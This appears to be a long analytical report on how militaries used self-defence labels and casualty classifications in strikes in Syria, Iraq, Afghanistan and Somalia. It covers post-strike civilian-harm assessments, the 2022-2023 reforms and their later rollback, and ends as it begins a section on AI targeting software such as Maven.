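Troops need something like the self-defence exception. Suppose a machine gun in a farmhouse has pinned down a patrol. Wes Bryant, a retired air controller who directed strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, writes in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) that approval for planned strikes can take hours, days or weeks. The patrol may have only minutes, and soldiers could die while an analyst looks up how many people usually live in a farmhouse.

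A hostile act is fairly easy to check afterwards, because it leaves wounded soldiers, damaged vehicles and radio calls for help, whereas hostile intent is a judgement about what someone is going to do. Bryant argues that a strike far from the front could still be self-defence, and gives three examples of possible targets: gun trucks closing in on friendly forces, an artillery piece within range of them, and an enemy commander who has organised earlier attacks and is coordinating more. The trucks and the gun are physical threats to particular people. The commander is harder to distinguish from an ordinary planned target, since enemy commanders normally coordinate attacks. If Bryant describes the rule correctly, an officer could honestly apply it to a large share of the strikes in a war.

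Troops also misread intent. Thomas Gregory of the University of Auckland reviewed hundreds of reports of incidents in which US forces had targeted Iraqi civilians. He told Michigan Public (2020) that in most of them soldiers had "simply misinterpreted" innocent behaviour as hostile. Because he looked at cases with civilian victims, his review cannot show how often soldiers judge intent correctly, but it does show that a false claim of self-defence can be sincere. Even running away can be read as either harmless or hostile. A US military spokesman said that some Syrian men would not have seemed threatening if they had run from a compound, but Gregory found cases in which soldiers fired on civilians because they were running away.

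### Talon Anvil and the 80 per cent

The best-known accusation that a unit misused the label concerns Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that chose targets in the war against ISIS. Dave Philipps, one of the New York Times reporters who revealed the cell in 2021, described its work in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. It had about 20 members, mostly from Delta Force, an elite army raiding unit. They watched drone video around the clock in three shifts and rotated out after about three months. Philipps estimates that the cell launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes in the air war, though secrecy prevents an exact count.

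According to the Times, relatively low-ranking people, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant, ordered most of the cell's strikes. Bryant, who quotes this passage, objects that such sergeants have years of training and that a senior officer either approved every strike or delegated the authority to a subordinate commander. The two descriptions are compatible, because under a delegation a sergeant could choose a target and call in the strike while a colonel remained formally responsible.

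Normally, a team had to observe a target for some time, find evidence of enemy activity and check for civilians. A commander then decided whether to strike, sometimes with a lawyer sitting alongside. The process could take minutes or weeks. A claim of self-defence let the cell call in aircraft directly.

*US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, an Irish Times reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that by late 2018 Task Force 9 was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the air strikes it called in. This figure, the one critics cite most, comes from an unnamed Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes. Task Force 9 was the classified unit in charge of US ground operations in Syria, and Talon Anvil was part of it. The task force usually only advised local troops, and its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines.

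Attacks on the Americans alone can't explain so high a share. But the rules also covered the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led militia that did most of the ground fighting, and applied to hostile intent as well as attacks. A militia on the offensive needs a lot of air support under fire. To separate real emergencies from convenient labels, an investigator would need to know how far each target was from friendly troops and how long the cell had been watching it. If a commander had refused a target on the normal route and the cell then hit it in self-defence an hour later, that would be especially strong evidence of a convenient label. No public breakdown of the strikes includes these details.

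The public evidence about the cell's purpose is testimony. Philipps said on Fresh Air that the cell began to call the vast majority of its strikes self-defence because the commander with authority over targets would too often "say no or wait". Stars and Stripes (2021) summarised officials' claims that the cell used this justification improperly on numerous missions, even when targets were far from the fighting. A former officer who had deployed several times with the task force said that it interpreted the rules broadly, and that a strike on a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases qualify as self-defence. Bryant calls this misleading, because intelligence about the people in such a car could show that they were preparing an attack.

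Philipps's account, if accurate, supports the strongest of the three claims, that people used the label because of what it let them avoid. But it is a reporter's summary of what unnamed officials told him, and he quotes no order or message in which a member of the cell gives that reason. His account also concerns avoiding review in general, and none of these sources describes the cell choosing the label because a casualty estimate had exceeded a limit. The NCV was removed from the general method in 2018, so the cell may not have had such a limit to avoid by the end of that year.

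A strike in March 2017 illustrates the impatience that Philipps describes. The cell told its drone crews that it wanted to use all their weapons that day. It had intelligence that a building in Karama, a farming village, was an ISIS command centre, but the crews wanted to wait because they saw no movement and picked up no enemy radios or phones. The cell ordered a 500-pound bomb, and women and children came out of the smoke. The crews counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. Central Command told the reporters that the strike never happened. Philipps does not mention which label the cell gave the strike, so the case is evidence of haste but not of relabelling.

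Others in the military and the CIA objected during the campaign. Pilots refused to drop bombs, and intelligence analysts argued with the cell over a secure phone. CIA officers alleged that in about ten incidents the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. According to the former task force officer, the Pentagon's inspector general investigated and concluded in a secret report that all the strikes were legal. If both the allegation and that finding are right, the inspector general accepted that the strikes were proportionate even though the task force expected civilian deaths.

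Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated, and put it at ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. Skipped safeguards could explain this, but so could the difficulty of fighting ISIS, which, as Philipps acknowledges, deliberately placed itself among civilians. Bryant cites a 2018 review of civilian casualties which found that delegating authority over strikes "did not directly cause any increase". That review covered 2015 to 2017, before the date of the 80 per cent figure, and its finding is about who approved strikes rather than how they were labelled. Comparing self-defence strikes with planned strikes in the same campaign would be more useful than either Lewis's figures or the review.

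### The Baghuz strike

By March 2019 the last ISIS fighters were trapped beside the Euphrates near the Syrian town of Baghuz, in a camp that also held tens of thousands of women and children. On 18 March an American F-15E jet bombed a crowd there, and the task force logged the strike as self-defence.

Central Command gave its version in November 2021, after the Times sent it the findings of its investigation. Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reproduces the full text with comments. According to Central Command, as many as 200 fighters attacked at about 4 a.m. and caused more than 30 SDF casualties. After 10 a.m., an SDF position in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes and reported that the area was clear of civilians. US special forces nearby said they could see none either. By then most of the drones had used their missiles and left. The task force's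 one remaining drone had only a standard-definition camera, and its operators could not make out any civilians.

A second drone was filming the same ground in high definition for the air operations centre in Qatar. The task force did not know the drone was there, and the people in Qatar did not know a strike was coming. Three people who saw the footage told the Times that two or three men with rifles walked near a crowd of women and children without appearing to fight anyone. After the first bomb, one of the analysts typed, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Five minutes later, when ground forces saw people fleeing, the jet dropped two more bombs.

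The Times reported that the later bombs weighed 2,000 pounds each. Central Command at first agreed, and said the military's own investigation had found the strikes proportional because no smaller bombs were available. It later issued a correction saying that all three bombs weighed 500 pounds. Just Security objects that the investigation's reasoning matches no recognised definition of proportionality. A lack of smaller bombs does not reduce the expected harm to civilians or increase the military advantage.

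The innocent explanation is stronger here than for Talon Anvil's strikes in general. General Michael Garrett, who reviewed the case for the defence secretary, found that the ground commander had confirmed a hostile act or hostile intent and had repeatedly been told that no civilians were in the area. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), he concludes that the commander acted reasonably on the information he had, although some of it was inaccurate. If the commander believed that no civilians were present, his estimate of civilian casualties would have been zero, so the strike would have met any limit and he would not have needed to label it to avoid one.

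The label could still have mattered by shortening the search for civilians. The coalition had watched the camp by drone for weeks, and officers knew where groups of women and children gathered to eat and sleep. A slower review might have given the commander this information or revealed the second drone. The military's first investigation recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes and coordinating with any coalition surveillance in the area. Central Command says it has implemented both recommendations. Just Security points out that this amounts to admitting that such checks are feasible even in self-defence.

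Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer on duty in Qatar, reported concerns that the unit had added details to its strike log to justify a claim of self-defence. He later told Senate staff that a unit had intentionally made false entries. If he was right, someone strengthened the case for the self-defence label after the strike, when it could no longer affect approval but could have protected those responsible. Garrett rejected the allegations of concealment. He agreed with the inspector general's office that a hotline complaint from August 2019, the month Korsak filed his, was unsubstantiated, and wrote that some of the assertions rested on false or inaccurate information. The log is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the original entries with any later ones.

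Gene Tate, an evaluator in the inspector general's office, had seen the high-definition video, and his team called the allegation of a war crime "extremely credible". He says his superiors blocked the case and forced him out. The office replied that it had alerted the proper authorities at Central Command soon after the first complaint, according to Firstpost's *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021).

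### How the Baghuz reviews classified the dead

The count of the dead changed several times.

| Account | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's message during the strike | Not given | About 50 women and children | Not given |
| First damage assessment | Not given | Not given | About 70 dead in all |
| Central Command, November 2021 | At least 16 | At least 4 | More than 60 casualties |
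| Garrett's review, May 2022 | 52 | 4 | None reported |

Central Command explained the large unknown group by saying that the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child. It thought most of the dead were probably combatants and that more civilians had very likely died, but its published minimum for civilian deaths remained four.

Garrett's published summary contains no death toll, but the Pentagon gave his figures to reporters. *Pentagon review says troops didn't violate law in Syria airstrike* (Baldor, 2022) reports that, by his count, the strike killed 52 enemy fighters and injured two. It also killed four civilians (one woman and three children) and injured 15 (11 women and four children), according to the same figures. One of the dead fighters was also a child. The other 51 were adult men, according to a Pentagon spokesman cited in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon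 investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*.

So none of the 19 civilian casualties was an adult man. This could be correct if every man near the crowd was a fighter, and in the last ISIS camp many probably were. Reviewers would also get this result by counting every adult man as a fighter. CIVIC (2022), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, cites US officials who told the Times that the Pentagon did this in its assessment, whether or not the men were armed. In *US* (2022), Human Rights Watch writes more cautiously that the military "apparently" did so. Both organisations published their statements on 19 May 2022, two days after the Pentagon released the review, and both refer to the Times's reporting, so the statements may not be independent evidence. Philipps had said on Fresh Air that the wounded were among those sheltering by the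 river. Wounded fighters who can no longer fight are protected from attack, but a count based only on sex and age would miss them.

Between the two official accounts, the number of dead fighters rose by as many as 36 and the number of dead civilians did not change. Garrett's team reviewed 29 hours of video and 124 documents, and may have found good evidence about these people. The summary does not explain how the team decided who was a fighter.

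A rule about men cannot explain the whole disagreement, though, because the two accounts differ on how many of the dead were women or children. Garrett counted five, including the child classed as a fighter, while the analyst in Qatar reported about 50. Visitors the next day found piles of dead women and children, and satellite images from four days later suggest that someone had bulldozed the site. Human Rights Watch saw no sign that Garrett's reviewers had spoken to anyone outside the US military.

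If the officials' description of the review is right, the category lowered the recorded count and at least some insiders knew it. No one has produced evidence that reviewers chose the category for that purpose. They applied it three years after the strike, so it did not affect the decision to bomb.

### Kunduz, September 2009

A German case gives clearer evidence of why an officer used a label. On the night of 3 to 4 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, and the trucks got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base a few kilometres away, wanted aircraft, but the NATO command would send them only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although no NATO soldiers were near the tankers. The crews of the two American F-15E jets that arrived offered to fly low over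 the crowd around the tankers first as a warning. The Germans declined, and the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs.

Villagers had come to collect fuel. Investigators never established the exact number of dead, but Germany later paid the families of about 90 people.

The declaration does not look like an honest mistake about the facts, because Klein knew where his soldiers were. He may have read the term broadly, since he feared the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs against his base. Either way, he used the label to get aircraft that the rules otherwise denied him. The evidence does not suggest that he was trying to escape a limit on civilian deaths. An informant had assured the Germans several times by telephone that only insurgents were at the river. As at Baghuz, a commander who believed this would have expected no civilian casualties.

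German prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed no civilians were at the tankers. The Federal Court of Justice rejected compensation claims in 2016, holding that he had not breached his duties. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), brought by a father who had lost two sons, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. These decisions depended mainly on what Klein believed about who was at the tankers. An officer can therefore use a false label to obtain a strike and still avoid liability for the deaths, if he honestly believes that no civilians are there.

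### Somalia and "areas of active hostilities"

In Somalia, the self-defence label also gave the strikes a legal basis. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, describes an attack on 5 March 2016 in which US drones and jets killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp of the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The president usually justified such attacks under a 2001 law that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and forces affiliated with them. The Pentagon said it did not consider the men at the camp affiliated forces. It justified this strike, and three others in 2015, as the "tactical defense" of American troops and the African Union soldiers they supported.

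The label also affected civilian protection. President Obama's 2013 guidance applied the near-certainty standard, in effect a casualty limit of zero, to strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". Gaston quotes a 2016 New York Times report that, for strikes in self-defence, the military "routinely invoked a built-in exception" to these rules. The exception could cover strikes to help foreign partners even when no Americans were at direct risk.

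A real threat is a plausible explanation, because al-Shabaab had been attacking African Union bases and a camp full of trained fighters could be preparing another assault. But a training camp poses a much less immediate threat than a machine gun that has soldiers pinned down. If preparing to fight is enough to show hostile intent, nearly any enemy camp will meet that standard.

Gaston's research also suggests how the label could have spread without a plan to evade the rules. She draws on more than 75 interviews with commanders, military lawyers and others who had applied the rules. She traces the broad reading of self-defence to Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops stretched it to deal with ambiguous threats, and argues that this reading then influenced operations outside declared war zones. Officers who learned the rule in Afghanistan could have applied it in Somalia in good faith. She does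 not treat this as reassuring, because a doctrine with unclear limits can keep expanding even if everyone using it is sincere.

The government can also relabel the territory instead of the strike. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted the near-certainty requirement there. Suppose planners expected a strike on a camp to kill two herders nearby. Before the declaration, Obama's guidance would have barred the strike unless an exception applied. Afterwards, commanders could have carried out the same strike under ordinary battlefield rules if the military advantage justified the two deaths.

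The purpose of this relabelling was public, since General Thomas Waldhauser, who headed US forces in Africa, had openly asked for more flexibility and quicker decisions. The label could also have been accurate, because there was heavy fighting in parts of Somalia. The designation is more like Israel's decision to raise its limits in 2023 than a false entry in a strike log, because a known official openly took responsibility for relaxing the rule.

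The label also affects what the public learns. The government's 2016 totals of combatant and non-combatant deaths covered only strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Under that method, the two herders would appear in the non-combatant total only if they died before the designation.

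## How civilian deaths are assessed after a strike

A casualty estimate is a prediction, and checking it requires finding out whom the strike hurt. If planners mistake a family for fighters and no one discovers the error, the records will show zero civilian deaths, both predicted and actual, and the commander will appear to have stayed within the limit.

On 6 January 2017, a strike hit a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul that planners believed ISIS was using as a headquarters for foreign fighters. They expected no civilian casualties. According to Khan, the strike killed 16 civilians, and a nearby house that ISIS fighters did use was untouched. Reviewers had 82 seconds of video from after the strike, saw no civilian casualties in it and closed the case. The strike team had noted in its chat log that others were helping a wounded man out of the ruins, but had judged him to be an ISIS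 fighter. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of enquiries from the New York Times.

In June 2015, the Dutch air force bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike planned by the US military. The Dutch had a casualty limit of zero, and planners changed the weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths. Explosives in the factory then blew up, and military investigators found that as many as 70 people had died, an error too large to miss. The limit clearly influenced the planning, but changing the weapons counts as mitigation rather than reclassification. Planners had also assessed the nearest building of concern as a "shed", but Khan reports no evidence that anyone chose that description to keep the estimate down.

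### From a report to a finding

Before about 2014, the US military looked into civilian deaths mainly through formal investigations, which are slow and need a commander's order. During the campaign against ISIS it added a quicker procedure, the credibility assessment, because it was receiving more reports of deaths. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes how this procedure works. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced the study to meet a requirement from Congress.

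An assessment begins with a report of possible harm, which may come from a pilot, an image analyst, a victim's relative, a journalist or a monitoring group. Staff in a civilian casualty cell note the date, time and place and search the military's strike logs for a matching attack. If they find one, they usually ask the unit responsible for video, chat logs and any damage assessment. They then decide whether the strike "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties, which officials interpret as a probability of 51 per cent. They call the report "credible" if they decide it did and "not credible" otherwise. A commander reviews the finding and may order a full investigation.

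Most rejected reports are dismissed before anyone watches a video. In the files that Khan obtained, the military closed about a quarter of the "not credible" cases because the report lacked details such as a specific location or a date within 48 hours. It rejected more than half because staff found no matching strike in the logs, or found too many possible matches. In January 2017, for example, social media users reported that a strike had hit a funeral in western Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But the mourners had been sitting outside the dead man's family home, where the strike killed 11 people.

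A missing log entry is weak evidence that no strike took place. Staff sometimes typed entries by hand, and one operator told McNerney and colleagues that some records were certainly missing but could not say how many. The casualty cell often had the most trouble finding video and damage assessments for strikes in self-defence. Strikes labelled as self-defence, which skip the usual review beforehand as the previous section described, therefore also tend to leave less evidence for the review afterwards.

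### Why the real test is stricter than 51 per cent

On 20 March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa in Syria after concluding that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. Assessors had no photograph or video confirming civilian deaths, and they judged the reports not credible. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and learned that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. After Human Rights Watch shared its evidence, the military changed its finding to credible.

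McNerney and colleagues found that when strikes hit buildings, assessors often required positive proof from the military's own sources, which is a stricter test than "more likely than not". Aerial video cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study which found that, in Afghanistan in 2010, assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

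A short calculation shows how little an empty video should count for. Suppose an assessor thinks, from witness reports, that there is a 60 per cent chance that a strike on a house killed civilians. The video shows no bodies. If video misses such deaths 90 per cent of the time, and never shows bodies when there are none, the new probability is:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.57

The report is still credible under the official test. An assessor who rejects it because of the video has assumed that nothing happened because nothing was seen. The 90 per cent figure rests on only 21 cases from another war, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were 70 per cent, since the answer would still be 51 per cent.

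Even an assessor who applies the test correctly can get the total wrong. If ten strikes each have a 40 per cent chance of having killed five civilians, the best estimate of the total is 20 deaths, but the official count is zero because no single case passes 51 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent for each, the best estimate is 30 and the official count is 50. Evidence gathered from the air makes an undercount more likely than an overcount. McNerney and colleagues recommend that the military use ranges of estimates instead.

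### Khan's study of the files

Azmat Khan tested the military's assessments against evidence on the ground. Through information requests and lawsuits, the New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these cases credible, or about one in six. Between late 2016 and June 2021, reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the credible sites, they found the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses. They checked accounts against death certificates, hospital records, photographs and the wreckage.

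In the 1,311 files, Khan found that investigators had visited a strike site once and had interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Officers recommended full investigations in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases. No file contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary measure. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also examined it. An analyst who captured strike images said anonymously that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else". If that is true, some officers deliberately avoided evidence of civilian deaths, though the analyst did not connect this with a casualty limit.

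The military also undercounted civilian deaths in cases it accepted as credible. About 37 per cent of the credible reports began with earlier work on the ground by journalists or other organisations, and in those the official tolls roughly matched outside reporting. In the rest, Khan's team found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged. The comparison excludes the wives and children of ISIS fighters, whose details were hard to verify.

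Her figures on misidentification bear most directly on reclassification. The military's records attributed 4 per cent of cases to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites that reporters visited, this was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Some gap is to be expected, because a reviewer who accepts the label that planners gave a dead man has no misidentification to record. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, had predicted such an undercount in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 military study. (He is also a co-author of the RAND study, so the two sources are not fully independent.)

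The 35 sites were not a random sample, so they support only limited conclusions about the whole air war. Reporters needed a precise location and people who could describe what had happened. That probably favoured strikes on homes, where neighbours remember the dead, over strikes on roads, where the victim may have been a stranger. Cameras are worst at detecting deaths inside buildings, so the undercount at these sites may be larger than elsewhere. The sample therefore does not justify doubling the official toll of 1,417 or applying the 17 per cent to every strike. The findings about interviews and site visits are firmer because they describe all the files obtained, but those are fewer than half of the files that exist.

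Other counts also suggest a large shortfall in the official toll. The Intercept's *Pentagon Civilian Casualty Toll in ISIS War a Fraction of Independent Estimates* compared an official toll of 119 in November 2016 with at least 1,787 deaths recorded by the monitoring group Airwars, a ratio of 15 to one. Airwars (2023) later put the official toll at 1,437 and its own count at 8,198 or more, a ratio of just under six to one. Airwars had referred many of the cases that the military admitted. The remaining gap could be deaths that assessors never found, deaths they attributed to enemy fighters, or reports that were wrong.

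### Not found, labelled enemy or left unresolved

A dead civilian can be missing from the official count for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What happened to the death | Example | Official finding | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors did not find it | Funeral in Mosul, January 2017 | No matching strike | A better search, or a visit to the site |
| They found it but labelled the person an enemy | Tokhar, July 2016 | 85 fighters killed | Names and evidence of each person's status |
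| They could not tell whether anyone died | House in Al Qaim, July 2017 | Not credible | A category for open cases |

Only the middle row is reclassification. All three have the same effect on a limit, because none of these deaths counts against it.

Tokhar is a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 a special operations task force watched what it took to be a large group of ISIS fighters driving to three "staging areas" there, about two kilometres from the fighting. It concluded that no civilians were present, bombed the sites shortly before 3 a.m. and reported 85 fighters killed. After accounts of a massacre appeared online, the task force carried out a full investigation. It decided that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died, and it found no negligence or wrongdoing.

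Khan visited in December 2018. Survivors told her that about 200 villagers had been walking to the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to shelter in four houses, as far as they could get from the battle. They said ISIS had not been near the houses. The reporters listed the dead by name, house by house, and checked the names with local journalists and against public information. They concluded that the strike had killed more than 120 civilians, which is more than the Pentagon's toll for the entire campaign four months later.

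The two sides differ less about how many people died than about who they were. If the military's 24 civilians were in addition to its 85 fighters, it counted up to 109 dead, not far below Khan's figure. The official count would then have included most of the villagers, but as enemies. Some of the dead may have been fighters without the survivors knowing or admitting it, but for the official account to hold, this would have to be true of most of the people on a list of named villagers. The case is strong evidence that classifying people as fighters lowered the recorded number of civilian deaths, but it does not show that the task force knew this. Investigators who started from the belief that the trucks carried fighters could have reached their finding sincerely.

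### The car with five men and a child, or two men

The Combined Joint Forces Land Component Command's declassified *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR)* (2017) shows how assessors handled doubt in one case, a strike on a car in February 2017. Censors removed the location and the names.

Two armed surveillance aircraft were watching a compound where the command expected to find an important ISIS member. Five men and a child came out and stood in the street by a sedan. The officer with authority over the strike identified the wanted man among them and, based on undisclosed intelligence, judged the other four men to be fighters too. Two of the men left in a white van, and both aircraft followed it for about 30 seconds. By the time one turned its camera back to the sedan, the car was moving.

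A video screener reported five men and a child in a sedan, because the six had been standing beside the car when it went out of view. Another observer could see only two men. The car stopped twice, and two people got out and back in. The officer accepted the count of two men and no child, and decided that the strike would be proportionate even if the child was inside. After the strike, staff recorded the result as enemy killed in action (EKIA).

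The military's air operations centre reported that the strike might have killed or seriously injured a child. On 30 March an assessor recommended closing the case as not credible and gave four reasons: observers had confirmed only two men in the car, nobody outside the military had reported civilian casualties, the video showed no one dealing with bodies, and the officer had "reasonably disagreed" with the screener.

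Neither headcount accounts for everyone. If five men and a child were in the street and two of the men left in the van, three men and the child remained. Observers saw two men in the sedan, so the assessor's account leaves out one man and the child. They may have gone back indoors, which would make the finding correct. They may also have been in the car, because the back seat was not necessarily empty when two people got out at a stop. No adult man got out after the explosion, but that does not show whether a child was inside.

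The officer chose the lower headcount, which left a possible child out of the recorded count, and knew that the screener disagreed. There is no sign that the officer did this to reduce the count, and an officer who thought the strike proportionate at either headcount had less reason to. The released pages mention no casualty limit.

The form gave the reviewing general three options: credible, with an investigation; credible, without an investigation; or not credible, with no further action. It had no option for a general who thought that nobody could know whether the child was in the car.

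The same form led to the finding on a strike at Al Qaim, in western Iraq. According to the Combined Joint Task Force - Operation Inherent Resolve's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1148* (2017), a drone crew aimed at an ISIS official's vehicle, missed and hit a house 300 metres away. A fire engine came and people gathered outside, but the crew saw nobody carrying bodies, and the house had only slight damage. The assessor wrote that there was "insufficient evidence" of casualties and found the report not credible. Perhaps nobody was hurt, but someone who reads only the finding cannot tell whether the military had established that the house was empty or had only lacked evidence of casualties.

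### The military's replies

Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, responded to Khan's findings in 2021 by saying that an honest mistake, in a strike based on the best available information, is not in itself a cause for disciplinary action. That fits the law described earlier, which judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known. But his response concerns blame, and an honest mistake about who was in a house still makes the count of civilian deaths wrong.

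He also said that investigators might not be able to visit sites or interview people in hostile territory, and that ISIS fighters hid among civilians and used them as shields. Both points are fair. Much of Mosul and Raqqa was a battlefield when the reports came in, and few American troops were on the ground. But lack of access is a poor reason to conclude that no civilians died instead of leaving the case open. McNerney and colleagues also found that officials consulted outside sources too little before rejecting reports, though they could have phoned a monitoring group without physical risk.

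Urban accepted some of the criticism. He acknowledged that official figures may change, called confirmation bias "a real concern" and said there was more work to do on it. He spoke four months after a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, in a car that officials at first said was full of explosives.

### The reforms of 2022 and 2023

The Pentagon's main reform is an action plan it published in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. ProPublica traces the plan to the Kabul strike and the New York Times investigation. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting chief, told The Intercept (2022) that the plan would give the US military its first department-wide standard for civilian harm.

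The Department of Defense's instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (December 2023) made much of the plan official policy. It requires timely and thorough assessments of possible civilian harm in all US operations that involve force under rules of engagement, "regardless of sensitivity or security protections", so secret units like the one behind the Baghuz strike are not exempt. Assessors must collect information from external and public sources, and the department must archive its assessments and review them together for lessons. These rules address several of the failures in Khan's files, but the department's casualty report for 2024 still used the "more likely than not" test.

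The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the reforms' 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, issued instructions for the department and some commands, and built a data system that was due to start operating that October. Progress had been slow even before the change of administration. The committee in charge did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024.

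Work largely stopped after officials proposed major changes. By April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision on the proposals, but the department had already ended funding for the data system, lost or reassigned many of the specialists and stopped holding committee meetings. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the plan's final year ended in September 2025. The Inspector General warned that the department may not be complying with its own 2023 instruction, a policy that federal law requires it to have. The department's policy chief partly agreed with the report but rejected its recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

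Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its specialists, warning that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but it had one when it went into the Iran war. According to Turse, the protection centre went from 40 staff to nine, and officials told him that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

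The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, still follows the formal procedure in its report on 2025, counting casualties by the "more likely than not" test. It acknowledged 153 civilian deaths, most of them caused by two strikes in Yemen, according to Defense One. So the cuts have not stopped the department from admitting large numbers of deaths. But the total leaves out everyone killed in US air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

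In May 2026 the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) observed that the data system the department had stopped funding could have helped corroborate them. ProPublica cites a Washington Post report that the school in Minab was on a US target list and "may have been mistaken for a military site". That would fit the outdated military label suggested earlier, but the military had not published its investigation by late August.

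In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the original programme, with staff at every regional command. Defense One reports that the commanders supported the plan, which was still awaiting a decision in August.

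## AI systems that classify people and vehicles as targets

Software was used in the earlier stages of strikes years before the AI assistant for civilian-harm work that Turse reported. This earlier-stage software finds vehicles in drone video, scores people by how likely they are to be fighters, proposes targets and helps predict how many civilians a bomb will hurt. A casualty limit depends on all of these outputs because they help determine who counts as a civilian.

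### What the software does and what people decide

The systems described here are decision aids that produce labels, scores or recommendations, and a person orders the strike. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, the definition of an autonomous weapon used in United Nations treaty talks requires a single system that both selects and strikes targets, so a treaty would not cover software that only identifies them.

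Maven Smart System is the main American system, described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are responsible for checking the label. A user can then select the target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

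Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack that uses types of software that Airwars says armies already have. An army scores residents of a town from 1 to 10, based on their phone calls, social media and movements, and classes anyone with seven or more as an enemy. One man scores exactly seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the result. Later, software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males because of their size and gait. People approve every stage, but they start from a label that stands unless someone disproves it.

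| Step | What the software produces | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | A label on a vehicle or person in an image | Whether the label is right |
| Scoring a person | A number for how likely he is to be a fighter | Where to set the cut-off score, and whether to accept each result |
| Proposing a target | A ranked list of targets or weapons | What to attack, and with what |
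| Estimating casualties | A predicted number of people in a building | Whether to trust the number and approve the strike |

The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the Pentagon reportedly uses AI in Iran to evaluate whether an attack would be legal. Software used this way comes close to making the proportionality judgement, although the commander is still legally responsible for it.

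The value of human decisions depends partly on how many each person has to make. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not errors. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably much better. But a man's membership of an armed group is harder to identify than a tank, because it usually isn't visible in an image.

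### Lavender

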